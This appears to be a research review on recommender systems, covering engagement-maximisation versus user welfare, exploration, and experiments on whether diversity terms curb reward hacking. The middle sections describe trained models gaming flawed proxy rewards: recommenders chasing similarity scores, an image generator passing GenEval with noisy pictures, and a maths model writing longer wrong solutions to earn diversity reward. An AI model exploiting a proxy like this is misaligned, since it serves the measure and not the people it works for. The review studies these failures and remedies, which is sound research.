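Users who did not open the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign spent about the same total time on it in both groups, as expected if the boost worked only at night. Among people who had not used the app at those hours in the week before, late-night use was slightly lower in the boosted group. That difference could easily be chance, but it is the only hint that the reminders led anyone to go to bed.

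### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". They suggest that the platform had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity videos and therefore showed them too few to correct its estimate. The campaign made the recommender show these users videos it would normally have left out, and their responses provided the missing evidence.

Their model explains why ordinary viewing might not have corrected the mistake. Let $\theta$ be the share of celebrity videos that suits a user best, and $\hat{\theta}$ the platform's estimate, which is also the share it shows her. After a period of viewing, the new estimate is on average

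$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{new}} = (1-\omega)\,\hat{\theta} + \omega\,\theta,$$

where $\omega$ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the viewing data are more informative. Changing the recommender has a cost, so the platform acts on the new estimate only if it differs from the old one by more than some threshold.

For example, suppose the best share is 0.6, the platform's estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. If ordinary viewing gives an $\omega$ of 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.04, so the platform keeps the share at 0.2. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, so the platform doubles the share to 0.4 and keeps it there after the campaign.

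In this model, the share that suits a user best is by definition the share at which she watches most. A recommender that moves towards it will increase her viewing, but the model does not show whether she is glad of that. Luo and colleagues measured only behaviour and describe the consequences for users' welfare as an open question. The results were bad by the campaign's standard, which treated late-night viewing as unhealthy, but a user who discovered a favourite performer late at night may disagree.

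The main evidence for forced exploration is that recommendations changed after the boost had ended. Over the next eight weeks, games videos made up about 4.07 per cent of the boosted group's recommendations, compared with 3.92 per cent of the comparison group's, a relative increase of 3.9 per cent. In the same relative terms, anime rose by 2.5 per cent and sport by 1.3 per cent, while books fell by 2.4 per cent and cars by 1.8 per cent. Categories tended to gain more if, before the campaign, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. The boost applied only to the sleep reminders, so it could not have directly caused these changes.

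Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent in those eight weeks, much less than games, even though the campaign had supposedly revealed a taste for it. Luo and colleagues expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because its predictions for the others would already be fairly certain. The middle groups had the largest increases in celebrity recommendations, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

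### Could something else have kept people watching?

Luo and colleagues consider several explanations that do not involve learning by the recommender. The reminders might have persuaded people that late-night viewing was fun, brought the app to mind, or simply been a novelty. These effects should fade once the videos disappear, and they are unlikely to change the mix of games, sport and books in people's feeds.

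An advertising effect is harder to rule out. A video with a famous singer could make viewers want more celebrity content, and advertisements can have lasting effects on demand for related products. Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing what the platform recommended with the share of those recommendations that users watched. If the reminders had advertised celebrities, users should have become especially likely to watch recommended videos in related categories.

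People in the boosted group watched a larger proportion of their recommendations in almost every category, but the increase was not clearly linked to how close the category was to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the platform had also got better at picking videos within each category. The reminders might instead have made users fonder of the platform as a whole, but the boosted group spent no more time on live streams, which a separate system recommends.

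They reject habit as an explanation because it should have led people to repeat their old viewing patterns, but the mix of categories changed. However, they overlook the habit of staying up late. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who watch more at night may get more games and anime. A week of late nights could then lead to both more late nights and a different mix of videos, though it would still be unclear what had kept people up in the first place.

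Forced exploration seems to be the best single explanation of the whole pattern. However, Luo and colleagues could not observe the platform's estimates of users' tastes, so they inferred from feeds and viewing times that the recommender had learned. A stronger test would prevent the recommender from using the campaign data to learn about a random half of the boosted users. If their late-night viewing returned to normal sooner than the other half's, learning would be the likely cause.

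Learning may also have changed the comparison group's feeds, because both groups used the same recommender. If so, the experiment understates the effect. Luo and colleagues think any such influence was small, since only a tenth of users were in the boosted group.

### When engagement stops tracking value

In both the model and Luo and colleagues' account of the experiment, the recommender had too little information about some users, and showing them unfamiliar items provided more. Whether users benefit depends on how the service uses that information. A service that maximises engagement will use it to increase engagement, which is good for users as long as they engage most with what they value most.

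*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses when this condition fails. It assumes a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. The paper compares this platform to a party host who sees guests eating crisps and keeps refilling the bowl. The guests may want more crisps, or they may wish the host would take the bowl away.

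In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more, in the reflective sense. Each video she wants is worth $v$ to her, and each video she watches costs her 1 in time that she could have spent on something else. There is also a probability $m$ that a video triggers an impulse to watch the next one, whether or not she still wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". On average, the length of her session and its value to her are

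$$\text{videos watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{m}{1-m}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wants, and the second covers the ones she watches on impulse after she has had enough. Impulse viewing lengthens the session and lowers its value by the same amount.

Suppose a service that shows a user cookery videos is looking for other topics she would like. Each video she wants is worth 1.5 to her, or 0.5 after subtracting the value of her time. She wants five cookery videos per session, and none of them is moreish. She would want six science videos. She would also want five celebrity gossip videos, but their $m$ is 2/3, so she would watch two more on impulse.

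| Feed | Videos she wants | Watched on impulse | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Science | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Celebrity gossip | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Half science, half gossip | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

If the service explores only science videos, it finds that they lengthen sessions, switches to science and makes the user better off. If it also explores gossip, it finds that gossip lengthens sessions even more, so it switches to gossip and leaves her worse off than if it had never explored. More data on session length would not change the service's choice.

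The mixed feed, which averages the $q$ and $m$ of its two sources, is much better for her than gossip alone. But a service that selects by session length would reject it because it shortens sessions. Exploration can therefore lead to a narrower feed.

Moreishness can be good for users, since gripping videos may also be more enjoyable. Suppose making the cookery videos more moreish also raises the value of each video she wants, so that $v = 1.5 + m$. The value of her session then rises from 2.5 to a peak of 4.0, at 6.2 videos. If the service makes the videos more moreish still, the session grows to 11.9 videos and its value falls to zero. A service that tries small changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions would overoptimise in this way, because sessions keep getting longer after their value peaks.

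Beyond 11.9 videos, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's reflective side knows roughly what a visit is worth and stays away once the value falls below zero, so engagement rises steadily and then suddenly collapses. This assumption also limits the harm, because a user who foresees a bad session never starts it, but people who misjudge how long they will stay don't have this protection.

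Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's judgement as the user's utility. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment matters too would see less harm in the extra gossip.

They also proved that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users when no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable per item. Exploration is fairly safe under those conditions. When maximising engagement conflicts with what is best for users, the most engaging content must either be more moreish than the content that is best for them, or hold their interest longer while giving them less per item. An example of the latter might be a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

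The number of options also matters. In another version of the model, the user picks her next video from several thumbnails, each with an independent chance of triggering an impulse. If that chance is 10 per cent, two thumbnails will tempt her 19 per cent of the time and ten will tempt her 65 per cent of the time. More thumbnails also give her reflective side better videos to choose from, so the best number for her balances these two effects. In the cases Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, the number that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user, but they also found an example of the reverse.

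### Finding out which kind of engagement it is

A platform cannot tell moreish content from valuable content by session length alone, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users. Even a small sample could show whether changes that lengthen sessions also make users more satisfied with them. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

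Another test is to interrupt people. In the model, a break in the feed gives the reflective side a chance to take over. People who still want to watch will carry on, but those watching only on impulse will often leave. If many people leave at a break, the platform learns that its content is moreish, and the break has also benefited those who left.

Late-night viewing went up with the sleep reminders, even though they might seem to be breaks of this kind. One likely reason is that a celebrity speaking to the camera is appealing content, so the reminders may not have interrupted anything. Luo and colleagues' explanation suggests that the recommender may also have used people's response to the video as a sign of what they liked. Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves this out because it has no recommender that learns from the break. A plain pause screen that the platform kept out of its training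 data would avoid both problems.

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run similar campaigns to discover tastes they have missed, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the original aim of improving users' well-being. The conflict would be smaller if a platform judged such a campaign by whether users were glad of what the platform discovered. *Recommendation and Temptation* suggests letting people choose, before they see any tempting content, between a feed designed for enrichment and one based on engagement.

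An operator that has only behavioural data can still count returning users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users return only if they expect a visit to be worth their time, so longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that the content is moreish. This is a better signal than session length alone, but it is less reliable if people open the app out of habit.

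## Does a diversity term reduce reward hacking where the true goal can be checked?

A researcher could test whether a diversity term reduces reward hacking by training two systems on the same flawed proxy, adding the term to only one, and comparing how well each meets the true goal. This is seldom possible with feeds, because services can seldom measure user value. The comparison is easier when a program can check the result, such as the answer to a maths problem. Such experiments give cleaner evidence, but most of it comes from tasks other than recommendation.

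### Proxy rewards in recommendation

Recommendation has one checkable goal, accuracy. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* to compare rewards for a language model that recommends products by generating their titles. At each training step, the model proposes sixteen items for a user, and training makes the items that score above the group's average more likely.

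The rule-based reward gives 1 to the item the user chose next and 0 to everything else. The semantic reward measures how similar in meaning a proposed item is to the chosen one. The collaborative reward is the score that SASRec, a conventional recommender, gives the proposed item. In tests on Amazon reviews of industrial supplies and toys, the semantic and collaborative rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The rule-based reward and accuracy moved together. The table gives the share of test cases in which the chosen item was among the top ten recommendations.

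| System | Industrial supplies | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Semantic reward | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Collaborative reward | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| SASRec on its own | 10.9% | 5.8% |

The model that learned from SASRec's scores was less accurate than SASRec itself, so SASRec's own mistakes cannot explain the whole loss.

A similarity reward can favour the wrong item, even though the right one always scores highest, because the model can't predict for certain which item is right. Suppose a customer's next purchase will be a drill bit (probability 0.4), glue (0.3) or tape (0.3), and any two of these have a similarity of 0.2. Recommending the drill bit gives an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Recommending a workshop starter kit with a similarity of 0.6 to all three gives 0.6, although the customer will never buy it. Under the rule-based reward, the expected reward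 is 0.4 for the drill bit and zero for the kit.

The rule-based reward was hard to hack largely because it is almost the same as the test. Accuracy is itself only a proxy for user value.

When the model sampled its 16 proposals in the ordinary way, it kept proposing the same items, and diversity fell sharply during training. Generating 24 proposals and keeping 16, with a preference for different ones, only partly helped. Tan and colleagues therefore used beam search, which builds up several likely titles at once and guarantees that all 16 differ, giving the model more wrong items to learn from. With the rule-based reward, this raised the share of correct top-ten lists from 14.5 to 17.1 per cent for industrial supplies and from 8.2 to 10.9 per cent for toys.

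The experiments did not test whether a diversity reward reduces hacking. But the runs with the semantic and collaborative rewards appear to have used beam search, since the rule-based run in the same comparison did. If so, the model hacked those rewards even with sixteen different proposals at every step.

### Separating a penalty from a diversity weight

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison needed. It trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on proxies that cover only part of what makes a picture good. One of them, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. When the generator optimised this score alone, it produced pictures that passed the check but were noisy and had blurred backgrounds.

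The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original generator, which reduces hacking but slows learning. GARDO applies the penalty to only about a tenth of the pictures, those whose proxy scores look suspiciously high. Two other scoring models help to identify them. For a picture $x$, the suspicion score is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \frac{w_1(x) + w_2(x)}{2},$$

where each $w$ is the share of other pictures in the batch that $x$ beats according to one scoring model. A picture that beats 95 per cent of the others on GenEval, but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two models, has a suspicion score of 0.70. He and colleagues call this gated regularisation. They also regularly replace the original generator with a recent copy of the one in training, so that the penalty does not tie it to an outdated starting point.

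GARDO's diversity weight works separately from the penalty. The generator makes 24 pictures for each prompt, and the training method gives picture $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes pictures like those with positive advantages more likely, and pictures like those with negative advantages less likely. GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between the picture and the most similar of the other 23. If two pictures both start with an advantage of 1, a near-duplicate at a distance of 0.05 ends up with 0.05, while a more distinctive picture at a distance of 0.4 ends up with 0.4. Negative advantages stay the same, so being unusual cannot make up for a low proxy score, as with the multiplicative surprise reward for recommenders.

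To check for hacking, He and colleagues used several other models, including PickScore and HPSv3, which predict which pictures people prefer and play no part in the gate. The runs on GenEval gave these results:

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Proxy alone | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
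| GARDO without the diversity weight | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Optimising the proxy alone lowered HPSv3 by 2.97. The gated penalty recovered 1.88 of that, and the diversity weight another 0.66. PickScore fell by 0.48, of which the penalty recovered 0.18 and the weight 0.24. When He and colleagues instead trained the generator to put legible text in pictures, the penalty alone recovered all of the PickScore loss and 70 per cent of the HPSv3 loss. Adding the weight recovered the rest of the HPSv3 loss and did not change PickScore. Overall, the penalty reduced hacking most, and adding the diversity weight usually reduced it a little further.

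This is the most direct evidence that a diversity term can reduce hacking, but He and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and their judges were models, not people. They tested the diversity weight without the penalty only on a toy problem in which the score was the goal itself. The weight may work less well on its own when the proxy is flawed, because a picture that exploits the proxy in an unusual way keeps more of its advantage than one that exploits it in the usual way.

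Low diversity is not a reliable sign of hacking either. With a different training algorithm, GARDO improved the pictures' HPSv3 score from the original 9.70 to 12.17, while their diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57.

### A diversity reward that was itself open to hacking

In maths problems with known answers, a program can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leaves little room for hacking. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, which adds a diversity reward to such a system to make a language model try more approaches. The model writes eight solutions to each problem and earns extra reward for each one that differs from the other seven, measured either by its wording or by the share of its formulas that appear in none of them.

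When every solution earned this reward, the model wrote much longer solutions that earned more of it, and its test scores fell sharply. The same happened when only wrong solutions earned the reward. A penalty for length stopped the solutions from growing, but the scores stayed poor.

Making the diversity reward small would not have solved this, because DIVER calculates advantages in the same way as GARDO. Suppose all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, seven have a diversity of 0.5, and one has a diversity of 0.9. The last one's advantage is then

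$$\frac{0.9\lambda - 0.55\lambda}{0.132\lambda} \approx 2.6$$

for any positive weight $\lambda$, because the weight cancels out. A single correct solution among seven wrong ones would get exactly the same advantage if there were no diversity reward. On problems the model cannot solve, it would therefore learn to be different just as strongly as it learns elsewhere to be right.

Hu and colleagues solved the problem by paying the diversity reward only for correct solutions:

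$$r'_i = r_i + \lambda \times \min(d_i, \sigma) \times \mathbf{1}[\text{solution } i \text{ is correct}].$$

Here $d_i$ is the solution's diversity, $\sigma$ caps the reward, and $\lambda$ shrinks during training so that the model explores mainly at the start. If all eight solutions are wrong, they now all earn zero, so the model learns nothing from their differences.

They also present a proof that their diversity reward does not change which policies are best, whatever its weight. But by their formula, the diversity reward for a finished solution adds up to its discounted diversity. Without the restriction to correct solutions, a large enough weight would favour a varied wrong solution over a repetitive right one, so the restriction is still needed.

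With the restriction in place, DIVER averaged between 42.3 and 43.1 per cent on six sets of maths problems, depending on the measure of diversity, compared with 40.7 per cent for a similar system without the diversity reward. It also did better on questions outside mathematics. These gains show that diversity helped the model search for answers, but they don't show that it can correct a flawed goal, because the reward for correctness was sound from the start.

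Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, also gave a bonus only for correct solutions. They trained a language model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for solving them with reasoning that an earlier, fixed version of the model would have been unlikely to produce. On a test of 100 hard maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, it solved 36 at least once, compared with 29 for a model trained without the bonus. The gain on a single attempt was modest.

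Training without the bonus made the model much less likely to propose a tentative idea or abandon a failing approach. The bonus restored much of this behaviour, which may be why it helped most when the model had many attempts.

### When there are many right answers

An entropy bonus spreads a model's attempts over both right and wrong answers, so its effect should depend on how many right answers a problem has. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on four tasks, including Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target from three or four given numbers, and a variant called Countdown-3. They counted the correct solutions in a sample of 200 problems from each task, then measured how the bonus changed the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right.

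| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always gives the same answer to a problem, and that answer is right half the time. Its chance of success is 50 per cent whether it makes one attempt or eight. If it instead picks at random from 20 possible answers on each attempt, its chance of being right at least once in eight attempts is 34 per cent when one answer is correct and 99.6 per cent when ten are.

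Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways, including difficulty. But the pattern could explain why some studies of language models recommend raising entropy and others lowering it. In these experiments, a penalty on entropy improved results in mathematics and worsened them in Countdown.

Gai and colleagues therefore proposed treating right and wrong answers differently. Their method gives extra reward for correct solutions the model was unlikely to produce, and it discourages the model from spreading its mistakes over many unlikely wrong answers. Across several models and sets of maths problems, this raised the success rate by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64 attempts.

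### Real readers' ratings

QD-Rec, the system that combines a language model with a bandit, was tested on children's books using readers' star ratings from Goodreads, so its results can be checked against what people said they liked. Ishida and colleagues compared the full system with a simpler version that picked books at random and wrote reasons for them without drawing on earlier ones.

For a reader of series and young adult fiction, the average rating fell from 4.17 stars with the simpler system to 4.15 with the full one, while diversity rose from 0.463 to 0.480. For a reader of picture books, the rating fell from 4.19 to 4.12 and diversity rose from 0.475 to 0.485. The full system also kept more recommendations for both readers.

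These results suggest that variety can increase with little loss in ratings, but they provide almost no evidence about reward hacking. The star rating served as both the goal and the reward, so there was no gap between them to exploit. The system could also recommend only books that these two readers had already chosen and rated, which ruled out many bad recommendations.

The full system's gains were larger in the tests on company acquisitions. For Disney, for example, average quality rose from 2.40 to 2.91 out of 10. But these scores came from the same language model that supplied the rewards, so they would also have risen if the system had learned to exploit that model's weaknesses.

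### What carries over to feeds

Rewarding diversity only when an answer is correct requires a way to check correctness. A feed has no such check. If clicks were the test, a post about a celebrity quarrel would pass as a correct answer, and survey responses are too scarce to use instead.

GARDO's gate looks easier to adapt. A service could compare the ranker's scores with a second model's predictions of users' survey answers, and hold back items that the ranker scores far higher than the survey model does. This would target items like the celebrity quarrel directly, whereas a diversity term would only limit how many similar items appear together. The gate would fail if both models made the same mistakes, which is likely if the service trains the survey model mainly on clicks. None of these experiments tested a gate on a recommender.

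The finding about the number of right answers probably applies to feeds too, though none of these studies tested it there. Someone browsing for a film might enjoy hundreds of those on offer, so varied recommendations would do little harm. But only two or three videos may be useful to someone fixing a particular tap, and a varied list could leave those videos out.

The gains from repeated attempts are less likely to carry over to a feed. A program can easily discard 31 wrong maths solutions and keep the right one, but a feed's user has to check the recommendations herself, and each poor one takes up space and some of her attention. Results for a single attempt are therefore a better guide to her experience, and diversity improved those by less than three percentage points on the maths problems.

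## What happens to users in live experiments?

Operators test an added term by randomly assigning some users to a recommender with the term and others to the same recommender without it, then comparing what the two groups do. These tests can involve millions of people and run for weeks, so they are good at detecting changes in behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the changes benefit users, because most of the tests measure benefit by engagement or by a model's prediction of what users would say.

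### Equal diversity, different results

Chen and colleagues ran an especially useful comparison at Google, because two of their methods, the entropy bonus and the multiplicative surprise reward, produced almost the same diversity in different ways. They first tested several versions of each method on records held out from nearly a billion user histories, then tried some of those versions on a live platform.

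In the table, accuracy is the average precision of the top 50 recommendations. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topic clusters. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that the user engaged with and whose topic was new to them in the past year. The last column shows the live results for the platform's main measure of enjoyment.

| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity | Live enjoyment |
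|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (baseline) |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Surprise reward, by topic | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Better |
| Surprise reward, by provider | 0.059 | 0.807 | 0.039 | No change |

The heavier entropy bonus and the topic-based surprise reward both raised diversity to about 0.86, but serendipity fell by 11 per cent with the bonus and rose by 19 per cent with the surprise reward. Unlike the bonus, the surprise reward counts only new topics that users take up. Of the two, only the surprise reward improved users' enjoyment in live experiments, and it also increased the number of days on which they returned.

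Users might simply have preferred the system with the surprise reward because it was more accurate than the one with the heavier bonus. Accuracy fell by 10 per cent with the surprise reward (the paper's text gives 13.7 per cent, which does not match its table) and by 24 per cent with the heavier bonus. The lighter bonus is evidence against this explanation, because it was about as accurate as the surprise reward but brought no significant gain in enjoyment. However, it was also less diverse, so no single comparison isolates the effect of serendipity. When discussing these results, Chen and colleagues call the link between serendipity and long-term experience a hypothesis.

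The provider-based version rewarded engagement with a video from an unfamiliar provider, whatever its topic. It raised serendipity under this definition from 0.078 to 0.087, but users' enjoyment in the live experiment did not change. A viewer who gets her usual pasta recipes from a different cook, for example, has hardly found a new interest. A recommender can therefore raise a plausible surprise score without visibly benefiting users.

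With the topic-based reward, the gain in enjoyment grew over the six-week experiment. Each week, users in this group engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened. The effect would probably have faded if people had merely been curious about a change in their feeds.

In a separate two-week test, Chen and colleagues added the marker for successful past surprises to a system that already used the surprise reward. Enjoyment and return visits rose further, and more of the casual users, who are active on one to four days in a fortnight, became highly active "core users". The control group also had the surprise reward, so the additional gain came from the marker.

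The paper gives the sizes of these live effects only in charts and never defines the enjoyment metric. If the metric consists of watch time or likes, the experiment shows that rewarding surprise can increase engagement more than rewarding variety does, but not whether users were glad of the extra viewing.

### Why an ordinary test can miss the benefits

Exploration can also benefit users outside the group that receives it. Suppose an exploring recommender shows an unknown cook's first video to some users, and many of them like it. The control group's recommender can then show the same video, because both groups share one catalogue and usually one pool of training data. Both groups gain a good video, but only the exploring group was shown the untested videos that turned out to be bad. Su and colleagues note that ordinary tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement, or a negative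 one.

They solved this by splitting the videos as well as the users between the exploring group and the control group. Users get recommendations only from their own group's videos. All of a provider's videos go into the same group, so a provider's success in one group cannot carry over to the other.

The share of videos being explored also has to match the share of users exploring them. Suppose a new video would get 100 exploratory views if all users explored the whole catalogue. If only 5 per cent of users did, it would get five, too few to make a difference. If those users explored only 5 per cent of the catalogue, a new video in that 5 per cent would get 100.

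Su and colleagues used this design to test reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. They counted how many videos became successful, ignoring positive responses a video received while it was still eligible for the slots. The slots could therefore help a video get started but could not directly add to the positive responses counted for it.

| Positive responses needed | Period | Change in number of videos |
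|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

About 50% more videos reached 10 million positive responses in the exploring group than in the other group, so exploration did not only find videos with a small following. The gap between the groups in the seven-day counts also widened over time. Su and colleagues attribute this to providers in the exploring group making more videos that went on to succeed. Each group had only part of the usual catalogue, so the gain could be different with the full one.

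### Does a larger choice satisfy users more?

People who like a video might have been just as happy watching something else, so Su and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how a smaller catalogue would affect users. For four weeks, they hid a random share of all videos from each user in the treatment groups. Each user lost a different set, so no video disappeared from the platform. Each group received 5 per cent of the platform's traffic.

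The researchers kept the number of candidates constant. To hide 20 per cent of videos, for example, a retrieval system that normally nominates 100 would nominate 125, leaving about 100. The ranker had as many videos to choose from as before, but they extended further down the retrieval system's list.

The outcome was the number of "satisfied daily active users", people who use the service on a given day and have interactions that a model predicts they would rate as satisfying in a survey. This number fell significantly. The drop grew roughly linearly as more videos were missing, and it also grew over the four weeks. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart.

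Su and colleagues conclude that exploration increases satisfaction by enlarging the set of videos that people can discover. Each of the two experiments supports one step of this argument, but random removal is an imperfect test of what exploration adds. It hides a user's established favourites along with obscure videos, and losing a favourite may hurt more than discovering a new video helps. Su and colleagues chose random removal because hiding only videos found by exploration would have tied the result to one exploration system. They also expect the benefit to level off once a catalogue is large enough.

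Two other tests measured satisfaction more directly. In one, Su and colleagues gave 0.3 per cent of traffic to their Thompson sampling ranker for six weeks. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily compared with the control group, and users responded positively to 1.25 per cent more topics. As in an ordinary test, both groups shared a catalogue, so the result may have missed part of the benefit.

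The other test separated what a recommender learns by exploring from any harm exploring does to its users. Su and colleagues trained one model on data from an exploring group and another on data from a non-exploring group. They then served both models in the same production system, with no exploration. The model trained on the exploring group's data led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months. This is strong evidence that exploration can supply information a recommender lacks. But both models had the same goal, so the test does not show whether better information makes up for a bad goal.

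### Results from 2026

A more recent experiment at Google produced much smaller changes. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to describe each user's interests from the titles of videos they had watched. For each interest, the model also proposed three related topics that might be new to the user. At each request, the system picked one known interest and one new topic at random, retrieved matching videos, and passed them to the usual ranker.

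After more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics users engaged with were each 0.04 per cent higher than in the control group. The number of active users and the number of users with several lasting topics were each 0.03 per cent higher. All four differences were statistically significant. On a platform with a billion active users, 0.03 per cent is 300,000 people, so an effect this small can matter to the operator even if hardly any user would notice it.

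The rise in topics is about a thirtieth of the 1.25 per cent that Su and colleagues reported, although the two tests may have defined topics differently. The treatment also added videos on known interests, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from exploration.

Users saw thumbnails for videos on the new topics 40.91 per cent less often than for videos on known interests, but were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch the videos when they did. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the ranker holds back new topics that users would like. The ranker may instead have let through only the most promising videos on those topics, in which case showing more of them would lower the share that users watch.

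Wang and colleagues also surveyed thousands of people in the United States, and 71 per cent said they were strongly interested in more videos on a topic the model had identified from videos they had already watched. But the researchers did not ask about the new topics or whether people's recommendations had improved.

*NEXT* (2026) tested another source of exploratory candidates on a short-video platform with about 100 million users. A model that interprets images and text looked for videos that would follow logically from those a user had watched. Over several weeks, watch time rose by 0.53 per cent and the number of different videos shown by 0.51 per cent, with no significant increase in negative feedback. The paper counts the rise in watch time as a gain in user satisfaction, although watch time is only a proxy for satisfaction.

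### A reward for curiosity

The largest effects came from a term for curiosity, which Li and Tuzhilin (2026) describe in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* They started from a theory in psychology that people become curious when they notice a gap in something they partly understand. A viewer who has seen several films about whales may wonder about giant squid, while someone who knows nothing about the sea may not care. In their measure, the distance at which an item makes a user most curious is

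$$g^* = \tau(1-f).$$

Here $f$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the user already knows about similar items, and $\tau$ is the distance the user has grown used to, averaged over past choices with more weight on recent ones. If $\tau$ is 4, a user with an $f$ of 0.25 is most curious about items at a distance of 3, and a user with an $f$ of 0.75 is most curious about items at a distance of 1. A plain surprise score would keep rising with distance for both users.

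In 2021, Li and Tuzhilin added a simplified version of this measure to the ranking score of a large Asian video service. The month-long experiment covered 516,201 users. Click rates rose by 2.75 percentage points and completed views by 1.97 points. If the extra clicks had been mostly on clickbait, completed views would probably have risen much less.

Time spent rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The average video lasted about three minutes, so 2.75 more clicks per 100 recommendations should add only about 0.08 minutes per recommendation. Most of the additional time must have come from something other than the extra clicks, perhaps from people choosing longer videos or watching more of each one.

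The effect on click rates also varied widely by age. Compared with people who did not give their age, it was 11.46 points higher for users under 30 and 13.84 points lower for those over 60. Since the average gain was only 2.75 points and no more than a quarter of users were over 50, the term almost certainly made the oldest users click less. Li and Tuzhilin suggest that older people explore less, and they advise giving curiosity a lower weight for users who prefer familiar content.

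To check that their measure captured curiosity, Li and Tuzhilin asked a separate group of people how curious they were about particular films. Across 4,245 answers, the measure's correlation with reported curiosity was 0.636 when it used the distances designed into the survey, and 0.598 when a model calculated the distances, as it would in a working recommender. An older measure of unexpectedness reached 0.603. Representing the films another way raised the new measure's correlation to 0.621, so its advantage over simpler scores is small and depends on technical choices.

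People were generally less curious about films that seemed more novel or unexpected to them (correlations of about −0.37 for each). This supports the idea that a recommender can go too far from what a user knows. But people can be curious about something and still regret watching it. Li and Tuzhilin's examples of curiosity in marketing include headlines that omit the key fact of a story, a familiar form of clickbait. Their study did not ask the video service's users whether they were glad they had watched what they did.

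### Satisfaction and return visits are also proxies

Predicted satisfaction may be a weak test of exploration in particular, because the model that predicts it may have few survey answers about new or little-seen videos. Its predictions could therefore be least reliable for the group whose recommender has the added exploration term. Su and colleagues' measure also counts satisfied users, so someone who enjoys one video but regrets the next hour of viewing could still be counted.

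A platform can avoid the first problem by comparing survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a test that did this for seven days on 5.1 per cent of a short-video platform's main traffic. Its method, EASQ, trains the recommender on the few questionnaire answers available. Questionnaire satisfaction and watch time both improved. The test shows that survey answers can serve as an outcome in a large live experiment, but EASQ has no diversity or surprise term. It also trains on the same kind of answer that the test measures, which would make any flaws in the questionnaire hard to notice.

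Seven days is a short time to judge a change in someone's interests. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) says that "little to no published research" has followed users' experience of recommenders over time. The paper describes POPROX, a news platform that lets researchers test recommenders on regular readers and survey them repeatedly. Researchers can ask whether a recommender helps readers explore and develop their interests. They can also survey people who read their recommendations without clicking on anything, whose satisfaction they could not otherwise measure.

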